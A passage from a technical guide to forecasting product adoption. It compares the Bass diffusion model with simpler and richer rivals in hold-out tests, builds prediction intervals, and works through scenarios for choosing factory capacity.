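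| Version | R² on monthly additions | Median forecast error, 1 to 18 months ahead | 18 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| α free | 0.41 | 26.5% | 48% |
| α = 0.5 | 0.35 | 18.6% | 61% |
| Bass (α = 1) | 0.34 | 13.1% | 43% |
| α infinite | 0.33 | 8.8% | 18% |
| Straight line | – | 20.9% | 38% |

In France, the straight line had a median error of 4.9%, compared with 12.8% for the Bass model. Each country's median covers 477 forecasts, but the forecasts overlap heavily and all come from the same 35 months, so the rankings are less certain than they would be with 477 independent forecasts.

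### Setting up a hold-out test

In a hold-out test, the forecaster fits the model to the early part of a series and scores its forecasts on the rest. The model can do well at one cut-off by luck, so using several is better.

1. With twelve annual observations, fit the model to the first six, then the first seven, and so on up to eleven. This gives six forecasts one year ahead, five two years ahead and four three years ahead.
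2. At each cut-off, use only what a forecaster would have known then. This applies to any limit on m, prior, seasonal pattern or price as well as to the sales.
3. Make the same forecasts with simple rivals, and average the errors separately for each horizon.
4. If the test results will decide which model to use, keep a last stretch of data out of the test and score the chosen model on it once.

Four other forecasts are worth comparing with the Bass forecast. The no-change forecast repeats the latest period's sales. The logistic curve omits p, so it shows whether p improves the forecast. Under the Gompertz curve, F = e^(−b·e^(−ct)), sales peak when 37% of eventual adopters have bought, so it shows whether a longer right tail fits the data better. The average of analogues is the mean share of households that bought each past product, calculated for each year after launch.

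Forecast errors mean little without a benchmark, such as a no-change forecast, which repeats the previous year's sales. In the worked case, the no-change forecast has an error of 25% for the third year but less than 2% for the seventh. Even a poor model can look accurate near the peak, because sales change little from year to year there. Dividing the model's average error by that of the no-change forecast corrects for this. A ratio above 1 means that the model did worse than the no-change forecast.

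Forecasts of sales, the peak date and the final market size need separate scores. The biased estimates discussed in the section on early sales put the height of the peak within 2% of the truth, but their forecast for year twelve was only half of true sales. Forecasts of the peak date should be scored only when the data used to make them end before the peak, and the error is most naturally measured in years. The final market size can be scored only on products whose diffusion is nearly over, so the forecaster usually has to test it on older products.

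### Pooling many products

Sood, James and Tellis compared forecasts in *Functional Data Analysis* (2007), later published in a journal as *Functional Regression* (2009). They used 760 ownership curves, each for one product in one country, covering 21 products and 70 countries. They split the curves at random into ten groups and forecast each group with models estimated on the other nine. Their method, functional regression, summarizes the first years of a curve in four numbers, two for its level and two for its growth. It then uses the other curves to relate these numbers to what happened next. The version in the table also uses information about which product the curve belongs to.

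The forecasts use five years of data. Errors in sales are in percentage points of households that buy in a year.

| Average error | Mean of the other curves | Latest ownership level only | Bass | Functional regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in year 6 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Sales in year 8 | 1.45 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 0.69 |
| Sales in year 10 | 1.96 | 1.73 | 1.95 | 0.99 |
| Peak date, years | 5.8 | 5.1 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
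| Peak sales | 3.4 | 3.2 | 14.0 | 2.1 |

One year ahead, the Bass model was clearly more accurate than both simple alternatives. Five years ahead, it did no better than the average of the other curves, and it missed the peak date by almost ten years, compared with six for the average. Sood and colleagues estimated it with a genetic algorithm, the method that did best on pre-peak data in the comparison by Venkatesan and colleagues, so a poor search is unlikely to explain these errors. With ten years of data, the Bass model had the smallest error for the next year but missed the peak date by 7.5 years.

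A minority of very bad forecasts causes much of this. With five years of data, functional regression beat the Bass model on only half of the curves one and two years ahead, and on 64% five years ahead. Sood and colleagues show cases in which ownership barely changed for eight years and then jumped, after which the Bass forecast far exceeded actual ownership.

The test also makes functional regression look more accurate than it would be in practice. Because the split was random, a forecast for DVD players in one country could draw on the complete DVD curves of its neighbours, including years after the cut-off. A forecaster has that information only if the product launched earlier elsewhere. Sood and colleagues concede that knowledge of the product may not be available, and their sample leaves out every curve that had not yet peaked. Still, a regression on the Bass estimates of m, p and q,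 together with the product's identity, missed the peak date by only 3.4 years. Evidence about the same product in other countries therefore matters most for predicting the date of the peak, and the choice of curve matters little.

### Groceries

For cheap products that people buy often, even assuming an S-shaped curve can make forecasts worse. *An Empirical Comparison of New Product Trial Forecasting Models* (Hardie, Fader and Wisniewski, 1998) compared eight published models and three estimation methods on 19 new packaged goods. The published data give the number of households in a test-market panel that had tried each product by the end of each of 52 weeks. Simple models that did not allow an S-shaped curve produced significantly better forecasts than more complex ones, and models in which households buy at different rates tended to forecast better than models that treat all households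 as alike.

Ignoring differences between households can distort a forecast. Suppose 30% of households try a product at a rate of 10% a week and the other 70% at 0.5% a week. By week 12, 25% have tried it, and by week 52, 46% have. A model that assumes one rate for everyone and is fitted to the week-12 figure predicts 71% by week 52. Adding a ceiling on the share of households that ever try the product, and fitting to weeks 6 and 12, gives 39%.

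Maximum likelihood also gave more accurate and stable forecasts than nonlinear least squares in this comparison. One product's panel had only 1,300 households, so sampling error, which maximum likelihood allows for, was large. The result probably does not carry over to national sales of refrigerators. Hardie, Fader and Zeithammer (2003), in *Forecasting new product trial in a controlled test market environment*, again found it critical to allow for differences between consumers. They add that explanatory variables can improve accuracy, especially with fewer than 20 weeks of data.

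### Models built on what households can afford

In *Beyond diffusion*, Golder and Tellis's affordability model for consumer durables fitted past sales slightly worse than the diffusion model, but its parameters were more stable and its forecasts were better.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* compares the Bass model with a much more detailed model. The data cover about 42,000 households in Austin, Texas, that could have installed solar panels, of which 2,724 did. In the paper's main model, a household considers the financial return on a system and the number of neighbours within a mile who have one, and compares installing now with waiting. Souyris, Duan and their co-authors estimated every model on 33 quarters of data, up to early 2012, and used them to forecast the next five.

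| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Household choice, looking ahead to future costs and neighbours | 16% |
| Hazard model for individual households | 22% |
| Household choice, looking ahead to future costs only | 26% |
| Household choice, ignoring the future | 43% |
| Bass model | 47% |

They blame the Bass model's error on the missing S-shape, and add that early in a diffusion the economic and social motives of individual households determine how adoption proceeds. The Bass model uses only total adoption. Household data alone are not enough, though, since the model that left out the future did almost as badly. The main model's error rose to 55%, worse than the Bass model's, when the influence of neighbours entered it logarithmically instead of linearly.

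The 16% is probably too low for a fair comparison, because the authors tried some thirty specifications and chose among them by their errors in the same five quarters that the table reports. The Bass model had only one specification. The study also used a single cut-off and did not include a no-change forecast, so it does not show how hard those five quarters were to predict.

In all three of these comparisons, on solar panels, durables and the 760 ownership curves, the researchers' own model won. A forecaster who cannot tell which model will be most accurate can average the models' forecasts, because the error of the average can never exceed the average size of the individual errors. If one forecast is 20% too high and another 10% too low, their average is 5% too high. Meade and Islam's *Technological Forecasting* (1998) covers how to choose and combine growth curves.

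### From a single curve to an interval

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the actual figure with a stated probability, such as 95%. One way to build a 95% interval is to simulate many possible futures, sort the results and remove the lowest and highest 2.5%. The interval accounts for only the sources of error that the simulation includes.

The narrowest intervals come from Niu's random version of the Bass model, a pure birth process in which people adopt one at a time. A simulation of it divides time into short steps of length Δ. If S people have adopted so far, each of the other m − S adopts during the next step with probability (p + qS/m)Δ. In the worked case, cumulative adoptions at the peak average 460,500, with a standard deviation of only about 1,100. A 95% interval therefore extends about 0.5% either side of the average, which is too narrow for a manager to trust.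 In a market of 1,000 hospitals with the same p and q, the interval widens to about 15% either side and becomes useful.

The process leaves out everything that moves many buyers at once. Grasman and Kornelis (2019) allow for this by adding noise to the Bass equation. Let v be the gap between actual and predicted cumulative adoptions, and h the predicted number of adoptions per year. In Langrené and colleagues' account, the gap follows

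dv = h′(S)·v·dt + β·h(S)·dW

where W is a continuous random walk with standard deviation √t and β sets the amount of noise. The equation has a simple solution:

v(t) = β·h(S(t))·W(t)

The actual curve therefore runs ahead of or behind the predicted one by βW(t) years. If a typical year's sales miss the curve by 10%, β is 0.10. At the peak in the worked case, the standard deviation is then a quarter of a year, or about 27,500 adopters, 25 times that of the birth process. As sales tail off, a shift in time changes the total less and less, so the interval shrinks to zero width around m. The method treats the final market size, usually the least certain number in the forecast, as known exactly.

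Kanniainen and co-authors (2010) add noise to the logarithm of sales and let each shock fade over time. If the noise has a long-run standard deviation of 10% and shocks halve in a year, the 95% interval for annual sales widens for about three years, then stays at 18% below to 22% above the curve. Sales lost in a slump are never recovered in this version, whereas in Grasman and Kornelis's they are only delayed.

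The forecaster can include the missing uncertainty about the parameters by sampling from a Bayesian posterior, which is the distribution of p, q and m after combining the prior with the sales. The three are drawn together because a high m usually goes with a low p, and drawing them separately would produce combinations inconsistent with the data. Each draw gives a curve, and the simulation still has to add noise to it. The solar study took 1,000 draws but added no noise. The average error was 32 adopters a quarter, with a standard deviation of only 2.4 across the draws. Nearly every draw missed by a similar amount, which suggests that an interval made from them would have been too narrow.

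Past forecast errors reflect every source of error at once, provided they come from hold-out forecasts at the same horizon. It is best to record them as ratios of actual to forecast sales, because with an average error of 47%, a symmetrical 95% interval would extend more than 100% either way and include negative sales. If the next error is as likely as any other to be the largest or smallest, the range of n past errors contains it with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). Six errors therefore give only a 71% interval, and a 95% interval requires 39. A firm can reach that number by pooling errors from similar launches, but if its records cover only successful launches, the interval will not allow for failure.

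The simulated intervals don't include the error that arises if the Bass curve is the wrong shape. For Germany, the Bass estimate of the market for mobile social networking was 22.6 million users, with a standard error of 5.6 million, so the upper limit of its 95% interval was 33.6 million. The estimate from the version with α infinite, which forecast best for Germany, was 36.6 million. Forecasters can partly correct for this by simulating from several curves that fit about equally well and pooling the results, with each curve weighted by its accuracy in the hold-out test.

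### Scenarios for a capacity decision

A manager choosing the size of a factory needs to know what each size would earn in each plausible scenario. The updated forecast from the section on early sales puts m at 1.10 million, with a standard deviation of 0.27 on the log scale. This gives a 10% chance that m is below 0.78 million and a 10% chance that it is above 1.55 million. The launch rate pm and the growth rate q − p stay the same across these values of m. A further scenario, in which a rival takes 40% of sales, comes from outside the model.

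Suppose the factory runs from year five to year twelve and costs $300 per unit of annual capacity. Each unit sold earns $100 before that cost, and customers who cannot get the product buy something else. The table gives the profit in millions of dollars.

| Scenario | Highest annual demand | 90,000 a year | 120,000 a year | 160,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small market, m = 0.78 million | 91,100 | 23.5 | 14.6 | 2.6 |
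| Middle market, m = 1.10 million | 118,900 | 37.9 | 39.0 | 27.0 |
| Large market, m = 1.55 million | 158,000 | 45.0 | 56.3 | 57.8 |
| Middle market, rival takes 40% | 71,300 | 18.0 | 9.0 | −3.0 |

A planner who looked only at the middle curve would build for 120,000 units a year. That factory would earn $1 million more than the smallest one if the curve is right, about $9 million less if the market is small or a rival arrives, and $11 million more if the market is large. The choice between these two factories therefore depends mostly on whether a large market is more likely than the two bad outcomes together. The largest factory is hard to justify because it adds only $1.5 million even in a large market.

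It may also pay to build for 90,000 and leave room to expand. Demand in year four would be 77,600, 84,300 or 89,400 for the three market sizes, close enough that a price cut or a weak Christmas could make them hard to tell apart. In year five it would be 87,800, 101,600 or 112,800, and ordinary noise of 4% would rarely hide the difference between the smallest and the largest.
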